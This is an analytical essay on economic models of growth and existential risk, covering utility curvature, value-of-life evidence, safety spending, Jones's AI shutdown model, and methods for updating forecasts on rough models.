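Today's hazard has only a modest effect on the probability of survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. By a rough calculation, lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, with everything else unchanged, raises that probability from 65% to about 80%. The effect is modest because the planner in the safer world waits about 70 years longer before spending anything on safety, and the hazard keeps rising until then.

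### Why curvature works in both directions

A higher γ strengthens the case for growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, but in Jones's model it makes an earlier AI shutdown optimal. Both results arise because a higher γ makes people willing to give up more to stay alive as they grow richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, they spend more on protection, and better technology makes them rich enough to afford it. In Jones's model, they can't buy protection, so they can become safer only by switching off the AI.

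Evidence for a high γ would therefore show that rich societies will sacrifice a lot for safety, but not whether they should pursue it by continuing to grow or by stopping growth. It would still matter a great deal, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation humanity can survive forever only if γ is above 1.

### A test of curvature

Jones's utility function predicts how the value of life should change with income. The dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c), the welfare from that year divided by the welfare from an extra dollar. When consumption rises by 1%, the numerator rises by 1/v per cent, where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The denominator falls by γ per cent. The dollar value therefore rises by the sum of the two:

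income elasticity of the value of life = γ + 1/v

The elasticity here is the percentage change in the dollar value people place on a year of life when their income rises by 1%. With v at 6, it should be about 1.2 for log utility, 1.7 for γ = 1.5 and 2.2 for γ = 2. A 10% rise in income should therefore raise that value by about 12% under log utility and 23% at γ = 2.

Economists usually measure the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, that value is $10 million. Some researchers ask people directly, in stated-preference studies, while others look at how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs.

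Lashkari applies the test to published elasticities of 0.5 to 1, which imply a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, an awkward result for the models. But *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) collects a much wider range of estimates. The last column below shows the γ implied by each estimate, which is the estimate minus 1/6.

| Comparison | Elasticity | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| People with different incomes, stated preferences | 0.1 to 0.6 | below 0 to 0.4 |
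| Wage studies compared with one another | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| American workers, richest to poorest tenth | 1.2 to 2.2 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| United States, 1940 to 1980 | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Chengdu, China, 2005 to 2016 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Taiwan, 1982 to 1997, simple comparison | 2 to 5 | 1.8 to 4.8 |
| Taiwan, corrected for job choice | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

Most comparisons across people give a γ below 1, while simple comparisons over time give one above 1. The comparisons over time seem closer to what the models describe, which is a whole society growing richer over decades, but other things also change in that time. In Taiwan, for example, workers became older and better educated, and the rate of fatal accidents at work fell by almost half.

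The elasticity estimated from the Taiwanese data depends heavily on how income is measured. The estimated value of a statistical life rose fivefold while households' earnings from work rose by 60%. Output per person rose about 2.7-fold, so using it as the measure of income would cut the elasticity to about 1.6. Hammitt and colleagues also see a problem with wage studies, which measure the trade-off between pay and danger in the jobs workers have chosen, because those choices depend on workers' incomes and on which jobs are available.

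They therefore first estimate how pay rose with danger in each year and use this to calculate a value for each worker. Then they relate those values to household income, allowing for characteristics such as education, and the elasticity drops below 1. This method removes one source of bias, but the second step again relies on differences between individuals, so it may miss changes that affect everyone when a society grows richer.

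Evidence on how the value of life changes with income also counts against Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) use stated-preference studies from many countries and find an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer ones. At that rate, doubling people's incomes would raise the dollar value of a year of life by only 46%, so a year of life would be worth about 4.4 years of consumption instead of 6. People would then give up a shrinking share of their consumption for safety as they grew richer, whereas the existential risk Kuznets curve requires that share to grow.

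Other evidence suggests a higher γ. Hammitt and colleagues report that most estimates of people's aversion to financial risk, another measure of curvature, are around 1 or higher, and many exceed 5. In standard theory, the income elasticity of the value of life must be larger than this aversion, so the estimates of the two conflict. One possible explanation is that people can change their working hours, or that working more changes how they enjoy consumption. The elasticity can then be lower than γ, and the test above is no longer reliable.

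Clancy points to signs that rich countries are already giving safety more priority. The share of research devoted to health has risen, and so has the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules since 1970. This fits a γ above 1, but ageing populations and better medicine could also explain part of the shift.

Working hours provide another check on γ. Suppose someone lives on wages alone and enjoys leisure equally at every level of consumption. When their wage rises by 10%, an hour of work buys 10% more, but each purchase adds less welfare. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel and the person works as much as before. They work less if γ is above 1 and more if it is below 1. In Taiwan, real wages more than doubled over the period while monthly hours fell slightly, which suggests a γ a little above 1. However, the sample includes only full-time employees, many of whom may have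 had little say over their hours.

The economist Raj Chetty used labour-supply evidence of this kind in 2006 to set an upper bound on risk aversion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite him among their evidence for focusing on a γ above 1, but an upper bound can only show that γ isn't very high. They say they also chose this case partly "because it generates the important results". Jones prefers a higher γ partly because a low one would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. Choosing a value of γ for its implications is a reasonable way to decide what to study, but it doesn't show that γ is above 1.

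### The discount rate

The right evidence for the discount rate depends on how the rate is used. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it to predict how a planner will behave, so they can rely on the rates implied by people's actual decisions. Observing behaviour can't settle the rate for Clancy, who uses it to decide how much a distant future is worth.

Lowering the discount rate on welfare from 2% to 0.2% a year has different effects in the two models. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner with the lower rate would cut the long-run hazard at each level of technology by about 84%, but acceleration would still make survival more likely. In Clancy's model, with the experts' forecasts, the lower rate would change the preferred choice from faster science to a pause.

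### The returns to safety effort

Nobody has measured how much spending reduces existential risk. The β of more than 86 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion estimate rests on judgement. It can't hold for much larger sums, because giving up 5% of consumption would then remove almost 99% of all existential risk. The β of 2 in their simulation is too low for the first measures taken, because at that value the same $400 billion would remove only 0.13% of the risk, instead of at least 5.4%. Realistically, risk might fall steeply with the first spending and more slowly after that, but there is no evidence on how much spending it would take to reach that point.

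Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that the estimate would show diminishing returns to safety spending even if it were wrong by three orders of magnitude, but the margin seems smaller. Their argument requires the spending to remove a larger share of the risk than the 0.064% of consumption it costs, which fails if the estimate is too high by a factor of about 85. That margin is still wide, but guesses about existential risk can easily be wrong by that much.

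In his work on safety spending, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk from AI, and he also tries 20% and 80%. He told Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, that he couldn't give the exact right amount to spend, but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### What varying the inputs can and can't test

The result of Jones's spending model also depends on how the inputs are varied. Recommended spending always stays above 5% of GDP when Jones changes one input at a time, but it is zero in 33% of ten million random draws of all the main inputs.

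Testing one number at a time misses the effect of changing several together. In Jones's approximation, spending to reduce risk is worthwhile if the effectiveness of spending times the value of the avoidable risk is above 1, and in his baseline the product is 3. Halving either factor lowers the product to 1.5, so spending still looks worthwhile, but halving both lowers it to 0.75, and the best amount to spend is then zero.

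Random draws include such combinations, but that explains only part of the difference here. The draws also let the avoidable share of the risk fall to zero, while Jones's single changes never take it below 20%. The 33% figure depends on the range Jones chose for the extinction risk, so it isn't the probability that spending nothing is right. He draws that risk evenly from 0 to 2%, and when he raises the upper limit to 10%, zero is the best amount in only 13% of the draws.

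The answer also depends on whether growth and risk are correlated. Jones observes that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also most likely to be dangerous. In his first AI model, society should run the AI if growth divided by yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, which is about 6. Suppose growth is either 5% or 20%, and the risk is either 0.5% or 2%. If the two are unrelated, one of the four combinations, slow growth with high risk, has a ratio of 2.5, and society should shut the AI down in that case. If high growth always comes with high risk, and low growth with low risk, the ratio is always 10, so society should run the AI for a while.

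When nobody can justify a probability distribution for the inputs, a planner could instead choose the action with the best worst case, an approach Lashkari raises. If the yearly risk from AI that brings 10% growth could be 1% or 2%, this planner would assume 2% and leave the AI off, even with log utility. But this rule favours stopping only because stopping is safe in Jones's model. If the world without AI might also be very dangerous, either choice could have the worse worst case.

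None of these methods tests the equations themselves. All ten million of Jones's draws repeat the apparent units error from his March 2025 draft. A rough calculation suggests that, with the error corrected, the best amount would be zero in more than four-fifths of the draws.

An assumption built into a formula can produce the same false confidence. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, acceleration favours survival for any γ above 1 and any β above α. In Jones's first AI model, the safest choice is never to run the AI, for any growth rate and any yearly risk above zero. A million random draws from these ranges would all give the same answer within each model, because the first model sets ζ to zero and the second leaves out every danger except AI.

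## How much a rough model should move a forecast

When Aschenbrenner posted his draft on growth and existential risk in 2019, readers disagreed about how much it should change people's minds. In the discussion, *Existential risk and economic growth*, Max Daniel called the draft one of the most exciting pieces of research he had seen in years, and Trammell agreed. Daniel had helped organise the fellowship on which Aschenbrenner wrote it, and Trammell had supervised him. Another reader, Buck, was glad that someone had worked through the details, but thought people probably shouldn't let the model influence their beliefs very much. Shulman's objection to the single planner had persuaded him.

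Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and gives even odds that faster progress makes long-run survival more likely. She then reads about Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, in which a ten-year jump in technology raises the survival probability by 0.7 percentage points. She has to decide whether to change either number, and by how much, as she would with any other model in this literature.

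### What a rough model is good for

People who argue about the pace of technology may simply be assuming different things, and writing down a model helps them find out. In the 2019 discussion, a reader called riceissa compared growth to crossing a fixed distance in the rain. In ordinary rain, running keeps you drier because the drops fall on you for less time (ζ = 0). If the drops hung motionless, you would hit the same number at any speed (ζ = 1). Another reader later suggested the case of running at night on a forested slope, where most people would expect haste to make an accident more likely (ζ > 1).

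Having to give numbers can also clear up a confusion. Riceissa thought that stopping growth might cut existential risk from around 20% a century to around 1%. Trammell replied that the 20%, which came from Ord, covers the whole coming century, and that most of it comes from technologies not yet developed. In Trammell's illustration, today's hazard is 1% a century and comes mostly from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, so stopping growth would lower it only to something like 0.8%. These figures made it clear that the two had been comparing different quantities.

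The best-known evidence for trusting crude formulas is in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared ways of predicting how professors would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 1 would be perfect, though that figure is based on only 23 students. A formula with fitted weights for test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached 0.38. A formula that weighted the three equally reached 0.48.

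Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did.

Ignoring the models also has a drawback, because governments and funders affect the pace of technology whatever they do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also lacked large statistical trials. A forecaster who rejects every model still relies on intuition, whose assumptions are harder to inspect.

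### Why success with students doesn't carry over to extinction

Dawes could check his formulas against the ratings the professors eventually gave the students, but nobody can check a formula for extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to record it.

He does recommend simple formulas for some outcomes that nobody can measure, such as a student's eventual professional fulfilment. But they work only if people know whether each ingredient counts for or against the outcome, whatever the values of the others. Better grades, for example, are a good sign whether a student's test scores are high or low. In models of existential risk, people often disagree about the direction, and giving each consideration equal weight doesn't help someone who can't tell whether to add or subtract it. For example, a higher curvature of utility strengthens the case for growth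 in one model and for an early shutdown of AI in another.

Dawes's formulas also summarise observed cases, while the growth models show what follows from assumptions. His results support combining evidence by a consistent rule, but they give little reason to trust an untested theory because it is simple.

He also found that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements usually predicts better than the expert, because it applies the expert's own rules more consistently. Beckstead's break-even table for Open Philanthropy can help a forecaster in a similar way, by showing where her beliefs conflict. Suppose she thinks AI is as dangerous as everything else combined, that losing a year of safety research would raise AI risk by 3%, and that getting AI a year earlier would reduce the risk of extinction. In Beckstead's model, when AI risk equals all other risk, a one-year speed-up breaks even if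 it raises AI risk by 1.18%, so a 3% rise would increase the total risk. She has to give up one of her beliefs or explain why the model doesn't apply, though the table doesn't show which.

### What Aschenbrenner's draft should change

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts, with advice from Trammell, sorted the draft's conclusions by how much they depend on contentious assumptions. They think an undecided reader should move only a little towards believing both that faster growth lowers long-run risk and that survival depends on the scale effect, the difference between the exponents for danger and safety.

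Their main reason is that the draft keeps both exponents constant. If future safety technologies are far more effective than present ones, someone could measure today's exponents perfectly and still wrongly conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. Society might also switch to safer kinds of consumption, which would change the exponent for danger.

They are more confident in some weaker claims. One is that someone can believe in a time of perils without making many special claims about future inventions, because a simple model with plausible settings can produce such a period. This result is useful to anyone who had dismissed the idea as wishful thinking, though it shows only that a time of perils is possible, not that the world is in one.

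They also consider the claim that richer people would sensibly spend more on preserving their future to be robust. But the existential risk Kuznets curve requires people to spend a growing share of their income this way, not just a growing amount, and some of the survey evidence on the value of life casts doubt on whether they would.

Another claim on their list assumes that growth is inevitable and either always raises existential risk or always lowers it, but that nobody knows which. If it always raises risk, catastrophe will come anyway, so people might as well act as if it lowers risk and speed it up. The conclusion more or less follows, but the premise that the effect never changes direction conflicts with the draft's inverted U, and Snodin and Holness-Tofts say it is far from clear that the premise is true. The argument also leaves out any benefit of the extra time that slower growth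 might allow before a catastrophe.

"A little, but not much" is reasonable advice, but it doesn't include a number. A forecaster can get one in at least three ways.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

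P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues were thinking of particle colliders. One collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in an important part of its safety case.

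The correction makes the most difference to very small estimates. From the superforecasters' answers, Clancy infers a yearly extinction risk from engineered pathogens of one in 625,000. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to the experts' figure of one in 4,375 should use about one in 258,000, which is 2.4 times as high. With the 25% chance that Clancy gives the experts' figure, the average is about one in 17,000.

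Forecasters should also discount a model's claims of certainty for the chance that its argument is unsound. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a world that stagnates has no chance of surviving forever. If a forecaster thinks that argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and would give a stagnant world a 40% chance of surviving forever if it isn't, her estimate should be 20% rather than zero.

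To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculations are correct. The next numbers are only an illustration. For the claim that faster progress lowers long-run risk, the theory might be that societies buy more safety as they grow richer. The model would be a particular hazard function, with no added danger from speed. If the forecaster gives these a 50% and a 30% chance, and the calculations 95%, the whole argument has about a 14% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the claim is true. If it isn't, she goes back to even odds. Her probability for the claim is then

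1 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 57%

Calculation errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in roughly 11% of the statistical results. This literature contains errors too, including the one in Houlden's code and the apparent mix-up of units in Jones's draft on safety spending. But the forecaster's doubts about the calculations matter far less than her doubts about the theory and the hazard function. Complete certainty about the calculations would raise her 57% by less than half a percentage point.

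The hardest number to choose is P(X|not A), the chance that speed helps if the argument fails. Even odds make sense if the argument's failure would not be evidence for or against speed. But if she thinks it would most likely fail because introducing technologies quickly is dangerous, she might choose 40%. Her overall probability that speed helps is then about 49%, so she leans slightly against speed even though she has counted the argument in its favour.

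### Shrinking the estimate

A forecaster who cares about the size of an effect can use a method from GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. His example is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers. To stop a beer with a few enthusiastic reviews from topping the list, the site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. A beer with ten five-star reviews would therefore score 4.33, and one with a thousand would score almost 5.

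For an uncertain estimate, the prior plays the part of the extra reviews. It describes what the forecaster expected before she saw the estimate, and how sure she was. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, the best combined estimate is an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). When the prior centres on zero, this gives

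adjusted effect = estimate ÷ (1 + r²)

where r is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the prior. A prior centred on zero means that, before seeing the simulation, the forecaster had no idea whether a ten-year jump would help or harm. The table applies the formula to the simulated gain of 0.7 points.

| Width of the error compared with the prior | Weight on the simulation | Adjusted gain in survival |
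|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 80% | 0.56 points |
| Equally wide | 50% | 0.35 points |
| Twice as wide | 20% | 0.14 points |
| Three times as wide | 10% | 0.07 points |
| Ten times as wide | 1% | 0.007 points |

A wide error seems right because the result changes sign when a single unmeasured exponent changes. With an error three times as wide as the prior, the forecaster's expected gain falls to 0.07 points. If her prior had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, her probability that the jump helps would rise only from 50% to about 54%.

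The centre of the prior matters as much as its width. Someone who expected the jump to reduce survival by 0.5 points and gives the simulation a weight of 10% will now expect a reduction of 0.38 points. Karnofsky admits that priors are hard to justify. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten reviews, and he believes its rankings changed dramatically when it weakened its prior.

Shrinking is especially important for a funder who compares several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the chosen project will usually fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high.

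In the comments on the GiveWell post, Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior. Karnofsky replied that *Probing the Improbable* doesn't do this, because it multiplies a claim by the chance that the argument is right. The two methods differ most when claims are large. Suppose one person claims that the jump would add 0.7 points to survival and another claims 7, and that the standard deviation of each claim's error is as large as the claim. If each argument has a 10% chance of being right and the effect is otherwise zero, multiplying reduces the claims to 0.07 and 0.7 points. Adjusting them towards a prior with a standard deviation of one point reduces them to 0.47 and 0.14 points.

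Ord answered that a normal curve is the wrong prior for some problems, including the one in his paper. Under a normal prior, very large effects are almost impossible, so a rough argument can never give them much weight. The dispute matters much more when someone multiplies the change in survival probability by the value of a future lasting millions of years than it does for the probability itself, which can't change by more than 100 percentage points.

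### Updating only on the direction

The forecaster may trust a model's direction but not its numbers. She can then ask how much likelier its result would be in a world where speed really is safer than in one where it isn't. Bayes's rule multiplies her prior odds by that ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose careful modellers would conclude that faster progress is safer 60% of the time if it were, and 40% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is 1.5, so a model that reaches this conclusion would move someone from even odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. It would move someone at 20% to 27%, and someone at 80% to 86%.

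Nobody can measure this ratio, but one reason to keep it close to 1 is that economists choose their assumptions knowing roughly what will follow from them, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner did with curvature. If they would have built the same model whatever effect speed really has on risk, the ratio is exactly 1 and the forecaster should not change her forecast.

A second model in favour of speed would raise her probability from 60% to 69% if its result were equally strong evidence and independent of the first. But if it has the same planner, the same kind of hazard function and no danger from speed, it will almost always agree with the first, whether or not speed is actually safer. If it would agree 95% of the time when speed is safer and 93% of the time when it isn't, its agreement raises her probability only from 60% to 60.5%. If she mistakenly treated ten such models as independent, she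 would end up at 98%.

### When agreement between models counts

The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that when models with different simplifications reach the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those simplifications. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later added that we also have to find what the models have in common. We can expect the result only where the world shares that common structure, and we can't infer that it does from the models' agreement.

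Trammell and Aschenbrenner's two models differ in whether consumption or technology drives the danger, and only the 2019 draft requires the population to grow forever. The inverted U appears in both, so a forecaster can be more confident that it doesn't depend on those details. But both models rely on a single planner, so the second adds no information about what happens without one.

Changing an assumption can also show that a result is fragile. Snodin and Holness-Tofts report that when Trammell removed population growth from an early alternative model, catastrophe was no longer inevitable in the case where it had seemed to be, as long as curvature wasn't too low. That finding was provisional, but it was a good reason not to adopt the draft's most pessimistic conclusion.

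Agreement between arguments is most informative when each would still hold if the others failed. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for giving arguments of this kind. The first is that any tiny black holes would quickly decay. The second is that, even if they didn't decay, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars, where cosmic rays would have produced them. Two independent arguments that each have a 20% chance of failing have only a 4% chance of both failing. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%.

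### One long argument or many separate ones

Each of these calculations puts a number on a single argument. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky contrasts decisions based on one chain of reasoning with decisions based on many separate considerations. His example of a chain is a ten-step argument for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), whose author considers each step 50–80% likely. If the true probability of even one step is one in 100,000, or if the author has overlooked a step that unlikely, the calculated probability is far too high to be useful.

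The case for speed also requires five things to be true: the danger comes from having technologies, money can reduce it, people value safety more as they grow richer, governments act on those values, and safety work speeds up along with everything else. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 17%. Even if this argument fails, speed might still be safer for some other reason.

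Karnofsky prefers to look at a decision from several perspectives and limit the weight of any that is very uncertain, however large the effect it implies. A forecaster might consider the growth models alongside Clancy's forecasts about pathogens, statements by AI developers that safety is falling behind, and the long record of growth making people healthier. The simulation would then have a modest influence on the forecast, which wouldn't increase if its estimated gain were 7 points instead of 0.7.

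This protects her from a single bad number, but her choice of perspectives and weights is harder for others to check. Karnofsky concedes that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want. Some of the perspectives may also share a source, for example if developers and forecasters have all read the same few books about AI. Karnofsky recommends chains of reasoning for discussion and discovering new ideas, and separate considerations for the final decision. In the GiveWell post, he also observes that when learning a subject, people who rely on chains often ask naive questions at first but eventually understand it more deeply.

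### A procedure for the forecaster

Before reading a model, the forecaster should write down her forecast, including the period it covers and its definition of catastrophe. The period matters because the ten-year jump in the simulation makes the next decade more dangerous, even though it improves long-run survival. If she remembers only that speed lowers risk, she would lower her estimate for the next ten years when the simulation supports raising it.

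While reading about a model, a forecaster should list the assumptions whose failure could reverse the result, estimate roughly how likely each is to hold, and note what she would believe if it failed. She should also note which assumptions she has already seen in other models.

A constant hazard eventually makes catastrophe certain, and slowing down can raise total risk even where stopping would remove it. Both results follow mathematically from the assumptions, so if she had believed otherwise, she should change her mind completely, however unrealistic the model. Her views about the world should change much less. With the illustrative numbers above, her probability that faster progress makes long-run survival more likely rises from 50% to between 54% and 60%. She should use only one of the three methods, because applying them all would count the same simulation three times.

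A rough model should sometimes make a reader less sure of her view without persuading her of the opposite one. Beckstead published his calculation partly because it seemed to conflict with the view that faster AI research would raise the risk of extinction. A reader who was 90% confident of that view, but had never asked how much a year of safety research achieves, has a reason to lower her confidence.

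The forecaster should leave her forecast alone if she had already taken the argument into account, or if the change would be too small to notice. An adjusted gain of 0.07 percentage points makes no difference to someone who forecasts in whole percentages. She should also leave it alone if the model takes the answer to her question as an input. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the present hazard and the date of its peak, so their simulation is not evidence about how dangerous this century will be, and she should not change her 10% forecast of a catastrophe by 2100.
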